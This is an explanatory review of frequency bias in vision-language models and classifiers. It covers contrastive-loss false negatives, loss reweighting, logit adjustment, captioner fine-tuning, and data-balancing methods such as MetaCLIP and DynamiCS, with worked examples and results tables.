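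With CLIP's usual loss and a moderate batch size, AUC rose and then fell while the training loss kept improving. With batches of 4,096, AUC stayed near chance. This happened because many reports are true of many images. "The sphere is unremarkable" describes most scenes, but CLIP's loss treats it as wrong for every scene except the one it came with.

If $m$ of the texts in a batch are true of an image, a model that uses only facts must split its probability among them, so its loss can't fall below $\log m$. To get below this limit, it must learn irrelevant cues such as a report's wording. Gao and colleagues calculated the limit from the scene generator, and AUC peaked at about the point where the training loss reached it.

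Larger batches make the problem worse. At the start of training, one part of the gradient separates true texts from false ones, and another singles out an image's own text from other true ones. For a batch of $B$ texts, the squared size of the second part divided by that of the first is

$$\Gamma=\frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}.$$

If a fifth of the other texts are true of an image, $\Gamma$ is about 64 for a batch of 256 and about 1,024 for a batch of 4,096.

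The researchers then changed the loss to count every true text as correct. Training became stable at both batch sizes, and models trained on single sentences reached a nearly perfect average AUC. The abnormalities were as rare as before, so rarity had not caused the failure.

Gao and colleagues do not report separate results for rare and common abnormalities, but the averages limit how much the two can differ. If all 12 attributes count equally, an average of 98% requires at least 96% on the rare half. When training collapsed, the average was near chance, so the model was failing on common abnormalities too.

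Even so, AUC can miss frequency bias. If every scene with a rare abnormality scores 0.3 for it and every other scene scores 0.1, AUC is perfect, but a model that reports only abnormalities scoring above 0.5 never reports this one. The rare abnormalities are also not very rare, since 3% of the 40,000 training scenes is about 1,200 examples.

Gao and colleagues argue that false negatives (texts that are true of an image but that the loss treats as wrong) are especially harmful for rare findings, which already provide a weak training signal. In real chest X-ray data with batches of 128, a sentence reporting a fracture was also true of 2.1 other images on average, while "no lung opacity" was true of 84.9. By their formula, $\Gamma$ is about 2 for the fracture sentence and 258 for the opacity sentence. False negatives should therefore interfere much more with common statements that a finding is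 absent than with reports of rare findings. A model could still have trouble detecting fractures if it must compare "fracture" with "no fracture", because "no fracture" is true of most images.

### When frequency is enough to cause a gap

The evidence that frequency alone can cause an accuracy gap is strongest for classifiers that compare every class at each training step. Fang and colleagues' earlier experiment supports this conclusion, since adding images to large classes reduced accuracy on small ones. Contrastive training weakens the effect, but models can still fail on a class with one example or none.

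The digit experiments suggest that raw word counts can be misleading. Adding photographs of brown dogs would do little to help a model learn "brown" if their captions said only "dog". Better captions for the existing photographs might help more. Making all the abnormalities in CLEVR-Radiology equally common would not have fixed the loss, because many reports would still have been true of the same scene. Qu and Xie showed with their pasted images that rare combinations matter too.

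These experiments show what can cause a gap, but not how much each cause contributes in web data. The digit captions use only 26 different words, with no synonyms or mistakes, and the rendered scenes contain the same four objects every time. Wen and colleagues used real photographs, but at most a few million in their main controlled comparisons. They also found that the link between frequency and accuracy weakens with scale. The log-linear relation also held for synthetic training data, but that check didn't vary the frequency of a concept while holding everything else fixed.

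All three studies also leave out models that write text. A captioner normally compares the right token with its whole vocabulary at every step, as the classifier did when it was most biased. Wen and colleagues suggest that generative models may be more prone to frequency bias for this kind of reason. That would fit the earlier finding that LLaVA's accuracy followed the class frequencies in LLaVA's training data, while its CLIP encoder's accuracy did not. However, those frequencies did not come from the encoder's own training data.

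## Trials of reweighting the loss and adjusting the outputs

A model that compares every option at each training step, as classifiers and captioners do, learns how common each option is as well as what it looks like. Developers can counter this without collecting new images, either by giving rare categories more weight during training or by correcting the scores of a trained model.

### The main methods

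The classic method divides each example's loss by the frequency of its category. If $\pi_y$ is the share of training examples in category $y$, the loss becomes

$$L=-\frac{1}{\pi_y}\log q(y\mid x).$$

If traffic lights make up 80% of the examples and bollards 5%, each bollard counts 16 times as much as each traffic light.

Class-balanced batches instead change how often the model sees each example. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give a general formula for the probability of drawing an example from class $j$, which has $n_j$ images:

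$$p_j=\frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}.$$

Ordinary sampling has $q=1$. With $q=0$, every class is equally likely to be sampled, and $q=1/2$ is a common compromise. On average, class-balanced batches have the same effect on the loss as inverse-frequency weights.

Focal loss ignores frequency and shrinks the loss on examples that the model already gets right:

$$L=-(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q,$$

where $q$ is the probability of the correct category. With $\gamma=2$, an example at 90% keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one at 10% keeps 81%. Focal loss therefore helps rare categories only if they are also hard, and it emphasises mislabelled examples too. A class-balanced variant brings frequency back in by multiplying the loss by $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^{n_j})$. At $\beta=0.999$, a class with 5 images gets about 145 times the weight of a class with 1,280, compared with 256 times under inverse-frequency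 weighting.

Logit adjustment changes the scores themselves. A well-calibrated classifier's score for a category, $f_y(x)$, equals $\log p(y\mid x)$ plus a constant, so it includes the log of the training prior. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, remove that term by choosing the category with the highest value of

$$f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. The table works through an invented example with $\tau=1$.

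| Category | Training share | Model's probability | Log probability | After subtracting log share | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 80% | 60% | −0.51 | −0.29 | 13.5% |
| Parking meter | 15% | 24% | −1.43 | 0.47 | 28.8% |
| Bollard | 5% | 16% | −1.83 | 1.16 | 57.7% |

The ranking reverses because the image made a bollard about three times as likely as its training share, but made a traffic light less likely. The correction doesn't always favour the rarest category. If the model had given the parking meter 34% and the bollard 6%, the parking meter would have come first.

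Neural networks are often overconfident, which can make the correction too weak at $\tau=1$. If the model gave the traffic light 99% and the bollard 0.5%, the traffic light would stay ahead at $\tau=1$ but fall behind at $\tau=2$. On a ten-class test, Menon and colleagues reduced the error, averaged over classes, from 27.2% to 22.6% with $\tau=1$ and to 19.1% with the best $\tau$.

Developers can also build the correction into training by adding $\tau\log\pi_y$ to each score inside the loss and leaving it out when they use the model. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of ImageNet, the class-averaged error was 53.1% with ordinary training, 49.7% with correction after training and 48.9% with correction during training.

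Combining corrections can shift a model too far toward rare classes. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested logit adjustment on 100 classes with and without class-balanced batches. Adding the balanced batches raised tail accuracy from 26.1% to 31.4% but cut head accuracy from 62.4% to 48.7% and lowered overall accuracy.

Inverse frequency is also a stand-in for importance. If missing category $y$ causes harm $C_y$ regardless of which category the model names instead, choosing the category with the highest $C_y\,p(y\mid x)$ minimizes expected harm. Logit adjustment with $\tau=1$ is the special case in which $C_y=1/\pi_y$. A developer who knows which categories matter can use the actual harms instead.

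### Why weights can lose their effect

Loss weights influence which mistakes a model learns to avoid when it can't avoid them all. A large network can often fit every training example, and then the weights have little effect, because 16 times a loss of almost zero is still almost zero.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but the effect faded, and for most weights it was gone after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights gave the same answer about as often (82%) as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The 82% is somewhat inflated because it compares majority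 votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.

Theory for simpler networks suggests why the effect of reweighting fades. Once a network separates two classes, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. As it does so, the boundary moves towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their number or weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account along these lines.

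Byrd and Lipton also removed some of one class's training images and weighted the loss to compensate, but the networks were still biased towards the larger class. Penalising large network weights and using batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values) each restored part of the effect of weighting the loss. But the strength of the correction then depends on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

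Fading matters less when training is short. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle under the most extreme weights, but developers typically fine-tune it for three or four.

Luo and colleagues compared loss weights with logit adjustment on a dataset of 100 classes, where the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The test set has the same number of images for every class, so the last column is a macro average.

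| Training loss | Head | Middle | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 73.1% | 45.1% | 9.2% | 44.1% |
| Class-balanced weights | 72.8% | 44.8% | 11.9% | 44.7% |
| Logit adjustment | 65.3% | 51.7% | 31.9% | 50.5% |

The weights helped little, which would fit Byrd and Lipton's finding, although this comparison doesn't test whether their effect fades during training. Weights did help the tail when the largest class had only 10 times as many images as the smallest, raising tail accuracy from 44.5% to 55.8% but lowering head accuracy from 75.3% to 66.1%.

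Class-balanced batches have a different weakness because they repeat the same few pictures from rare classes. ImageNet-LT has about 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. If a pass keeps its usual length, balanced sampling shows each picture from a five-image class about 23 times per pass, or about 2,100 times over 90 passes. A picture from the largest class appears about eight times over the same 90 passes. The model can memorise the rare pictures, including their backgrounds. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* lists overfitting to the tail as a risk of oversampling.

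### Rebalancing only the classifier

Kang and colleagues asked whether unbalanced data harm a network's features or only its final classifier layer. They trained a network on ImageNet-LT with ordinary sampling, froze its features, and retrained the classifier for 10 passes on class-balanced batches. In this dataset, head classes have more than 100 training images and tail classes have fewer than 20.

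| Training | Head | Middle | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Class-balanced sampling throughout | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradual change from ordinary to balanced | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, then only the classifier retrained | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Retraining only the classifier cut the head-tail gap from 58.2 points to 34.5. Retraining the whole network on balanced batches instead gave lower accuracy in all three groups (55.4%, 45.3% and 24.5%). The features from ordinary training were evidently usable for rare classes, and further training on a few repeated images made them worse.

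This finding comes from sampling the same images in different ways, so it doesn't rule out that more pictures of rare things would improve the features. The remaining 34.5-point gap suggests that they might, because the retrained classifier no longer had a frequency advantage that could explain the gap.

Kang and colleagues got similar results without retraining by shrinking the classifier's longest class vectors, which tended to belong to common classes. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, this brought common, intermediate and rare classes to about the same accuracy. But Menon and colleagues found that although common classes had longer vectors after training with stochastic gradient descent, this pattern disappeared or reversed with Adam. The method may therefore not suit vision-language models trained with Adam.

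A model's learned prior can also differ from the label counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this prior from the average probability that the trained model gives each class, and uses that estimate for the correction. This added between 0.2 and 1.7 points to the overall accuracy of existing methods designed for long-tailed data.

### What the head pays

Most large gains on the tail came with losses on the head. In Luo and colleagues' table, logit adjustment gained 22.7 points on the tail and lost 7.8 on the head. On Places-LT, a set of scene photographs, it gained 22.2 and lost 4.0.

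The value of logit adjustment depends on how often rare categories come up in use, so an excellent result on a balanced test set may not carry over. Suppose the first model is given 1,000 images, 50 from tail classes and the rest from head classes. Logit adjustment would get about 11 more of the rare images right and about 74 more of the common ones wrong. It would be worth using only if an error on a rare image did at least 6.5 times as much harm as an error on a common one. That might well be true in the pneumothorax case, but it probably isn't for most photo search.

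### Fine-tuning pretrained vision-language models

Results differ when training starts from CLIP, because its features already cover many categories that are rare in the new data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) introduced LIFT, which trains a small set of added weights with the logit-adjusted loss. Changing all of CLIP's weights can reduce accuracy on tail classes. According to the same paper, a class with few training images may also look different in use than it did in training, which breaks an assumption of logit adjustment.

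Zhang and colleagues developed CUE to reduce the confusion that fine-tuning can cause between related classes. It gives each training image extra labels for similar classes, so the model is no longer penalised for treating them as related. The original CLIP picks some of these labels from the image, and a language model picks others from the class names. Both methods in the table use the same version of CLIP and the same number of trainable weights.

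| Test set | Method | Head | Middle | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | LIFT | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | CUE | 80.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| Places-LT | LIFT | 51.3% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Places-LT | CUE | 50.6% | 52.2% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| iNaturalist | LIFT | 72.4% | 79.0% | 81.1% | 79.1% |
| iNaturalist | CUE | 73.4% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 79.6% |

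On ImageNet-LT, the gap between head and tail classes is 8.7 points with LIFT and 7.3 with CUE, far below the 34.5 that Kang and colleagues reached. Most of that difference probably comes from pretraining, since CLIP may have seen thousands of pictures of classes that are rare in the fine-tuning set. These results therefore provide little evidence about categories that are also rare on the web. On iNaturalist, tail classes do better than head classes. For LIFT, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to excessive adaptation that harms head classes.

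Frequency bias is harder to correct when photographs have several labels, a setting closer to captioning. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to detect COCO's 80 object classes and measured average precision, which is high when images containing an object rank above images without it. Replacing the ordinary loss with focal loss left the score for rare (tail) classes at 23.7% and lowered the score for common (head) classes from 52.9% to 52.1%.

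The paper's own method, MORE, adds a small component to the network's weights during training. It penalises the component for changing the outputs on common classes more than on rare ones, which steers it towards the rare classes. Combined with focal loss, MORE raised the score on rare classes to 27.4% and on medium-frequency classes from 54.2% to 56.5%, but the score on common classes fell to 50.4%. The gap between common and rare classes shrank from 28.4 points to 23.0, partly because of that fall.

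Generative models can benefit too, at least when they choose from a fixed list. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos, split equally among 11 emotions. The model recognised rare emotions better and spread its answers more evenly over the list.

### From categories to words

A captioner that generates free text scores tokens, so it has no single score for a category such as bollards. Weighting every token by its inverse frequency would boost rare category names, but it would also boost misspellings and reduce the weight of words such as "a" and "on" that captions need. Weighting only the tokens that name chosen categories, as radiology researchers do with pathologies, avoids much of this problem.

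The right prior also depends on the preceding words. "Light" is not an especially common word, but it is very likely after "a traffic". NoLan subtracts the scores a model produces without the image, so it is in effect logit adjustment with a prior that changes from word to word.

Reinforcement learning makes the preference for common words stronger. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto explain how in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*. In the standard method, a captioner samples captions, scores them with CIDEr, and updates its weights using the gradient

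$$-\bigl(r(w)-b\bigr)\,\nabla\log p(w\mid I),$$

where $w$ is a sampled caption for image $I$, $r(w)$ is its score, and $b$ is the score of the caption from greedy decoding. A word that never appears in a sample can never earn a reward. Ordinary training has already given rare words low probabilities, so the samples contain mostly common words, and the rewards then push these higher still. The researchers sampled five captions for each training image and found that the reinforcement-trained captioner kept to common words much more than people or an ordinarily trained captioner did.

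### Teaching a captioner rarer words

Honda and colleagues adapted classifier-only retraining to captioning. In their simple fine-tuning, they freeze everything except the captioner's output layer and train that layer for one pass on human captions with cross-entropy. They use human captions in place of class-balanced batches because human captions contain more rare words than the model's own samples.

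Weighted fine-tuning also uses a frozen copy of the original captioner. It multiplies the two models' probabilities and computes the loss from the result:

$$p(w)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(w)\,p_{\text{old}}(w)}{\sum_v p_{\text{new}}(v)\,p_{\text{old}}(v)}.$$

Suppose both models start by giving a common word 90% and a rare word 10%. The loss is then 4.4 instead of the usual 2.3 when the human caption has the rare word, and 0.01 instead of 0.11 when it has the common word. For the product to match human captions, the new model would have to learn the human probabilities divided by the old model's, which is again logit adjustment, with the old model's probabilities as the prior.

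The table gives results for the strongest of three captioners on 5,000 COCO test images. The researchers measured distinctiveness by giving each caption to a separate retrieval model and counting how often the model ranked the right image first. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its image, without reference captions.

| Training | Different words used | Right image ranked first | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
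|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 935 | 26.5% | 112.2 | 74.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 753 | 26.6% | 127.7 | 75.0 |
| + simple fine-tuning | 1,458 | 30.6% | 118.7 | 75.6 |
| + weighted fine-tuning, new model writes alone | 1,776 | 32.5% | 103.1 | 75.8 |
| + weighted fine-tuning, both models write together | 1,964 | 33.5% | 107.2 | 76.1 |

Fine-tuning took around 10 minutes on one graphics processor. It did more than undo the effect of reinforcement learning, since the captioner trained only with cross-entropy also had a small vocabulary. Captions became more specific but stayed about nine words long. The original captioner gave four photographs the same caption, "a group of boats sitting in the water". After weighted fine-tuning, their captions mentioned a pier, a dock and boats tied together at night.

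Weighted fine-tuning also caused a large drop in CIDEr. Honda and colleagues argue that most of this drop comes from correct rare words that the references lack. Human captions scored only 88.4 when compared with other people's captions of the same images. A word missing from the references could also be wrong, so the researchers asked people to rate captions of 50 images. Weighted fine-tuning scored 3.34 for distinctiveness on a five-point scale, with the original captioner fixed at 3.00. Its correctness score was 4.45, compared with 4.42 for the original, and fluency was also practically unchanged. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the extra words were mostly mistakes.

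A wider vocabulary is only indirect evidence about rare categories. "Docked" is a rarer word than "sitting", but a captioner that uses it doesn't necessarily mention more rare objects. The trial didn't measure how often captions mentioned the rare objects in a picture, or how often they mentioned rare objects that weren't there.

Obliviate (2025) and PatchGate (2026) also adjust the output layer or the word probabilities, this time in newer models, but like the earlier work, they don't report separate results for rare objects.

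### Which errors these methods repair

Reweighting and logit adjustment mainly correct selection errors, because they change which category the model chooses when its features already contain evidence for the rare one. Generative models have many such errors to correct, given that a simple classifier using LLaVA's features did much better than LLaVA did when generating answers as text. In the classifier trials with severe imbalance, models usually lost 4 to 8 points on common categories and gained about 20 on rare ones. Captioners had lower CIDEr scores, with no measured loss of correctness.

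Recognition errors mostly remain. If a network doesn't learn from five training pictures what distinguishes a night snake from other snakes, raising its score for "night snake" will identify more night snakes only by also mislabelling other snakes as night snakes.

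## Trials of balancing the training data

Developers can also balance the training data by discarding some examples of common categories, showing the rare examples more often, or adding new examples of rare categories. Most large trials have relied mainly on discarding, because pictures of common things are plentiful on the web and new pictures of rare ones, such as night snakes, are hard to find.

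### Capping common concepts

OpenAI built the training data for the original CLIP from 500,000 search terms, taking at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each, but released few other details. Xu, Xie and colleagues reconstructed the process as an open algorithm, MetaCLIP, in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023).

MetaCLIP starts with its own list of 500,000 concepts. These include every entry in WordNet (a database of English word meanings), every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often occur together, and the titles of widely read Wikipedia articles. The algorithm searches each web caption for these concepts and drops captions that contain none of them. This removed about half of the English captions and left 1.6 billion, with an average of 3.5 concepts each.

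The next step is to count the captions for each concept. The counts were extremely uneven. About 114,000 concepts matched no caption at all, while 16,000 concepts, or 3% of the list, accounted for roughly 95% of the matches. The algorithm then applies a threshold $t$. If concept $k$ occurs in $n_k$ captions, it selects each of them with probability

$$p_k=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_k}\right).$$

Suppose $t$ is 20,000, "dog" occurs in 2,000,000 captions and "bollard" in 5,000. Each "dog" caption has a 1% chance of selection, so about 20,000 remain, while all 5,000 "bollard" captions stay. The ratio falls from 400:1 to 4:1.

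That calculation treats every caption as if it contained a single concept. MetaCLIP keeps a caption if any one of its concepts selects it, so the chance of keeping it is

$$1-\prod_k(1-p_k),$$

where the product runs over the concepts in the caption. If 5% of the "dog" captions also contain a rare concept, all 100,000 of those stay, along with 1% of the other 1,900,000. That leaves 119,000 "dog" captions and a ratio of about 24:1. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 of the 54 million captions containing "photo" remain, but their algorithm must keep more than that, because it also keeps captions such as one for a photo of an antique revolver. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) analyses the same kind of resampling mathematically, as one step towards an equal distribution of keywords, but allows only one keyword per caption.

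The rule also favours long captions. If a caption contains ten common concepts and each gives it a 1% chance of being kept, its overall chance is 9.6%.

The choice of concept list matters too. When Xu and colleagues built a list from the captions, the results were worse. Many of its rare entries were misspelled or poorly written, and the algorithm preserved them as if they were rare concepts.

### What the cap does to accuracy

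To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained the same small CLIP model on several collections. Every run processed 12.8 billion examples, so smaller collections were repeated more often.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web captions in any language | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| English captions | 400 million | 57.4% |
| Captions matching the concept list | 400 million | 60.8% |
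| All captions matching the concept list | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| The same captions, capped at 20,000 | 400 million | 65.5% |

A cap that discarded three-quarters of the matching pairs raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Better balance may not be the only reason, because the cap also removes many useless captions, such as "untitled photo". People rated how well the caption matched the image in 100 random pairs from each collection, and the average on a five-point scale was 4.41 with the cap and 3.72 without it.

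The size of the cap made little difference. Average accuracy over 26 tests was 57.5% with a cap of 15,000, 58.2% with 20,000 and 57.8% with 35,000, compared with 56.6% for the uncapped pool. Resampling the common captions during training, instead of fixing one sample in advance, raised the average to 58.5%.

Xu and colleagues do not report accuracy by concept frequency, but *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* gives scores for a slightly larger MetaCLIP model on Let It Wag!, a test of 290 rare concepts. The model scored 46.5% there and 70.8% on ImageNet, a difference of 24.3 points. The difference was 28.0 points for a model trained on LAION-400M and 30.4 for OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI had also used a cap of 20,000, so a cap does not guarantee good results on rare concepts, and the pool of captions it is applied to must matter as well.

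A suitable cap depends on the size of that pool. For a pool of 10.7 billion pairs, Xu and colleagues raised $t$ to 170,000, which kept the tail's share of all matches at 6%. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended this rule to more than 300 languages. For each language, their algorithm adds up matches from the rarest concept upward and sets the threshold where the total reaches 6% of all matches. In a language with only 10 million matches, the English threshold would leave almost every concept uncapped, and the common ones would dominate. Chuang and colleagues report that a single threshold for all languages worked less well than separate ones, as did a shared concept list, since a word such as "mit" means "with" in German but names a university in English.

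Adding the other languages raised English ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3% in a large enough model, but made a smaller model worse at English. The researchers also lengthened training in proportion to the extra data, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of balancing alone. The project's web page, *Meta CLIP 2*, describes the 6% rule as a simple heuristic.

### Balancing what the images show

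Capping the number of examples per caption word cannot balance objects that captions leave out. If a street photograph contains a bollard but its caption says only "Main Street", MetaCLIP counts the street and not the bollard. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) makes this objection, citing a web caption that reads "Certified pre-owned 2018". It proposes balancing the images as well, by grouping them by visual similarity and sampling from the groups.

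Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, counted objects in the images directly. They ran a tagging model over 128 million web images, then used a second model to locate each tagged object and remove doubtful tags. This left a vocabulary of 12,253 concepts. During training, their method draws 20,480 random pairs at a time and builds a batch of 4,096 from them, choosing one pair after another by the score

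$$h(i)=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right).$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of concepts in image $i$, $t_c$ is the target number of examples of concept $c$, $n_c$ is the number already in the batch, and $F_c$ is the number among the 20,480 candidates. A concept that has reached its target adds nothing. If the target is 10, a rare concept with 2 examples in the batch and 5 among the candidates contributes 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, while a common one with 9 in the batch and 2,000 among the candidates contributes about 0.1. In one comparison, a balanced batch contained 3,234 different concepts, compared with 1,945 in a random batch.

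The researchers compared their method with random batches and with a MetaCLIP-style cap that used the same image tags. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, a variant that scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking the captions in a batch.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Random batches | 17.3% | 5.1% | 12.2 points |
| CLIP | Capped concepts | 18.2% | 5.3% | 12.9 points |
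| CLIP | Balanced batches | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4 points |
| SigLIP | Random batches | 17.2% | 5.2% | 12.0 points |
| SigLIP | Capped concepts | 20.3% | 5.3% | 15.0 points |
| SigLIP | Balanced batches | 24.1% | 7.0% | 17.1 points |

Balanced batches improved accuracy on rare concepts, but ImageNet accuracy rose by more points, so the gap widened. The cap barely improved accuracy on rare concepts. All the scores are low because these models processed only 128 million examples, a hundredth of MetaCLIP's total, and low scores leave little room for a gap. Relative to its starting accuracy, CLIP improved more on rare concepts (47%) than on ImageNet (27%). SigLIP improved by about the same proportion on both.

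Balance isn't the best goal for every task. Ghosh and colleagues also built batches from the images with the most concepts, without balancing them. This raised CLIP's average retrieval accuracy on two sets of captioned photographs from 12.9% to 16.4%. Those photographs usually show several objects, whereas most ImageNet pictures show one. Captioning is closer to retrieval in this respect, so training data chosen to improve ImageNet accuracy may not be ideal for a captioner.

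### Balancing groups of similar images

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* introduced DynamiCS, a method that groups images without a concept list or tags. The image model DINOv2 turns each picture into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 50,000 groups, then merges groups that are nearly the same. One group might contain beaches and another tennis matches. In one collection, the largest groups had more than a million images and some had fewer than a thousand.

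If group $i$ has $c_i$ images and each pass through the data uses $T$ images in total, DynamiCS draws

$$S_i=\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\,T$$

from that group. This is Kang and colleagues' formula for sampling classes, applied to groups, so $\alpha=1$ means random sampling and $\alpha=0$ complete equality. The researchers chose $\alpha=0.2$, which turns a ratio of 1,000:1 into about 4:1. Larger groups still supply more images than smaller ones, whereas MetaCLIP's cap treats all concepts above the threshold alike. DynamiCS also repeats images from small groups, and it draws a new sample for every pass, so a model eventually processes many different images from the large groups.

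In short trial runs, $\alpha=0.2$ gave 39.2% on ImageNet and 20.2% on Let It Wag!, slightly better than complete equality between groups (38.5% and 19.5%) and much better than random sampling (33.8% and 13.4%). At $\alpha=2$, which favours large groups even more than the original data did, the gap between the two scores was smallest, but the scores themselves were by far the lowest, at 19.4% and 5.1%.

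Longer runs separated the effect of balancing from the effect of drawing new samples. Each run used half of the available images per pass.

| Sampling | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same half every time | 64.5% | 35.5% | 29.0 points |
| Random, new half every time | 66.2% | 36.2% | 30.0 points |
| Balanced groups, same sample every time | 68.0% | 43.7% | 24.3 points |
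| Balanced groups, new sample every time | 69.2% | 46.5% | 22.7 points |

Balancing the groups improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the rare concepts, but the rare concepts gained more, so the gap narrowed. Adding new samples without balancing helped ImageNet more than the rare concepts, while adding them with balanced groups helped the rare concepts more.

The researchers also divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 25 equal groups by how often their names occurred in LAION-400M's captions. They compared DynamiCS with RECLIP, a training method that reduces computation by using small images but doesn't balance them. With half as many training examples, DynamiCS was more accurate on rare classes and only slightly less accurate on common ones. Overall, it scored 65.0% on ImageNet and 42.1% on Let It Wag!, against 62.9% and 36.0% for RECLIP. Training took 163 hours of graphics-processor time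 instead of 280. Sorting the images into groups took about 31 more hours, but developers can reuse the groups for later models.

### Where common categories lose

Average accuracy across ImageNet's many classes can hide losses on particular common categories. Tests on narrower subjects show these losses more clearly, and MetaCLIP and DynamiCS produced similar patterns. The table compares each method with training on unbalanced data.

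| Test | Uncapped pool | MetaCLIP | Random sampling | DynamiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% | 50.7% | 65.2% |
| Aircraft models | 19.9% | 26.8% | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| Flower species | 64.5% | 68.5% | 70.6% | 75.9% |
| Pet breeds | 83.1% | 88.7% | 86.7% | 88.4% |
| Car models | 77.0% | 70.7% | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 58.2% | 41.5% | 53.3% | 41.2% |

Accuracy on birds rose by 13 to 15 points, while accuracy on cars fell by 6 to 9. The most likely reason is that the web has many car advertisements but few photographs of particular warblers, so balancing removes many car pictures. Results with other caps support this, as car accuracy fell from 72.0% with a cap of 35,000 to 70.7% with 20,000 and 69.4% with 15,000.

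The digit results have a similar explanation. The entries "1", "2" and "3" are among the 20 most common in MetaCLIP's list, with 30 to 47 million captions each, and the cap removes most captions that contain no rarer concept. Most of those captions probably have nothing to do with handwriting, but some would have helped the model learn what digits look like. Digit scores also vary a lot between runs, so the car results are stronger evidence that balancing can lower performance.

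Only one of the 200 species names in the bird test matched MetaCLIP's concept list, so the gain on birds did not come from protecting those names. It could have come from other rare words in captions about birds, or from cleaner captions in general. An improvement on a specialised test therefore doesn't show that the algorithm balanced the categories in that test.

DynamiCS has a different weakness because it groups whole images. An image of a bollard in a busy street probably falls into a large group of street scenes, so balancing makes it less likely to appear in training. Counting objects, as Ghosh and colleagues do, avoids this as long as the tagging model can recognise a bollard. But tagging models also learn from long-tailed data, so they may miss the rare objects that are most important to count.

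### Balancing associations

Even when two categories are equally common, a model can link one of them too closely to something else. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with perceived gender and occupation. Neither men nor women are a rare category, but the experiments are among the most thorough on how data balancing affects CLIP. The researchers trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs.

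They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is the difference between a group's share of the data and the share that the developers want. If men appear in 80% of the pictures and the target is 50%, it is 30 points. Association bias is the difference in how often a label occurs with one group and with the others:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid s=1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid s=0]\,\right|,$$

where $s$ marks the group and $y$ marks the label. If 3% of the pictures of men show pilots and 1% of the pictures of women do, the association bias for pilots is 2 points. For data with several groups and labels, each measure takes the largest difference.

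The balancing algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 that brings both biases in the data close to zero, then samples examples according to those weights. This removed about 10% of the data. A second version also removed the association between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases. It included these because a cockpit resembles other machinery, so a model could still associate pilots with men if other pictures of machinery mostly showed men.

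To measure representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues checked whether CLIP scored "man" or "woman" higher for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which give no evidence of either. Balancing the data reduced the preference, and balancing the related things as well reduced it further. The data at the end of training had the most influence. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training removed much of the preference, and a model that switched from balanced data to the original data soon acquired it.

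Association bias changed more slowly. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last. Including related concepts made association bias worse, probably because the balancing algorithm couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once. A short period of balanced fine-tuning can therefore correct a general preference for one category, but links between categories take longer to undo.

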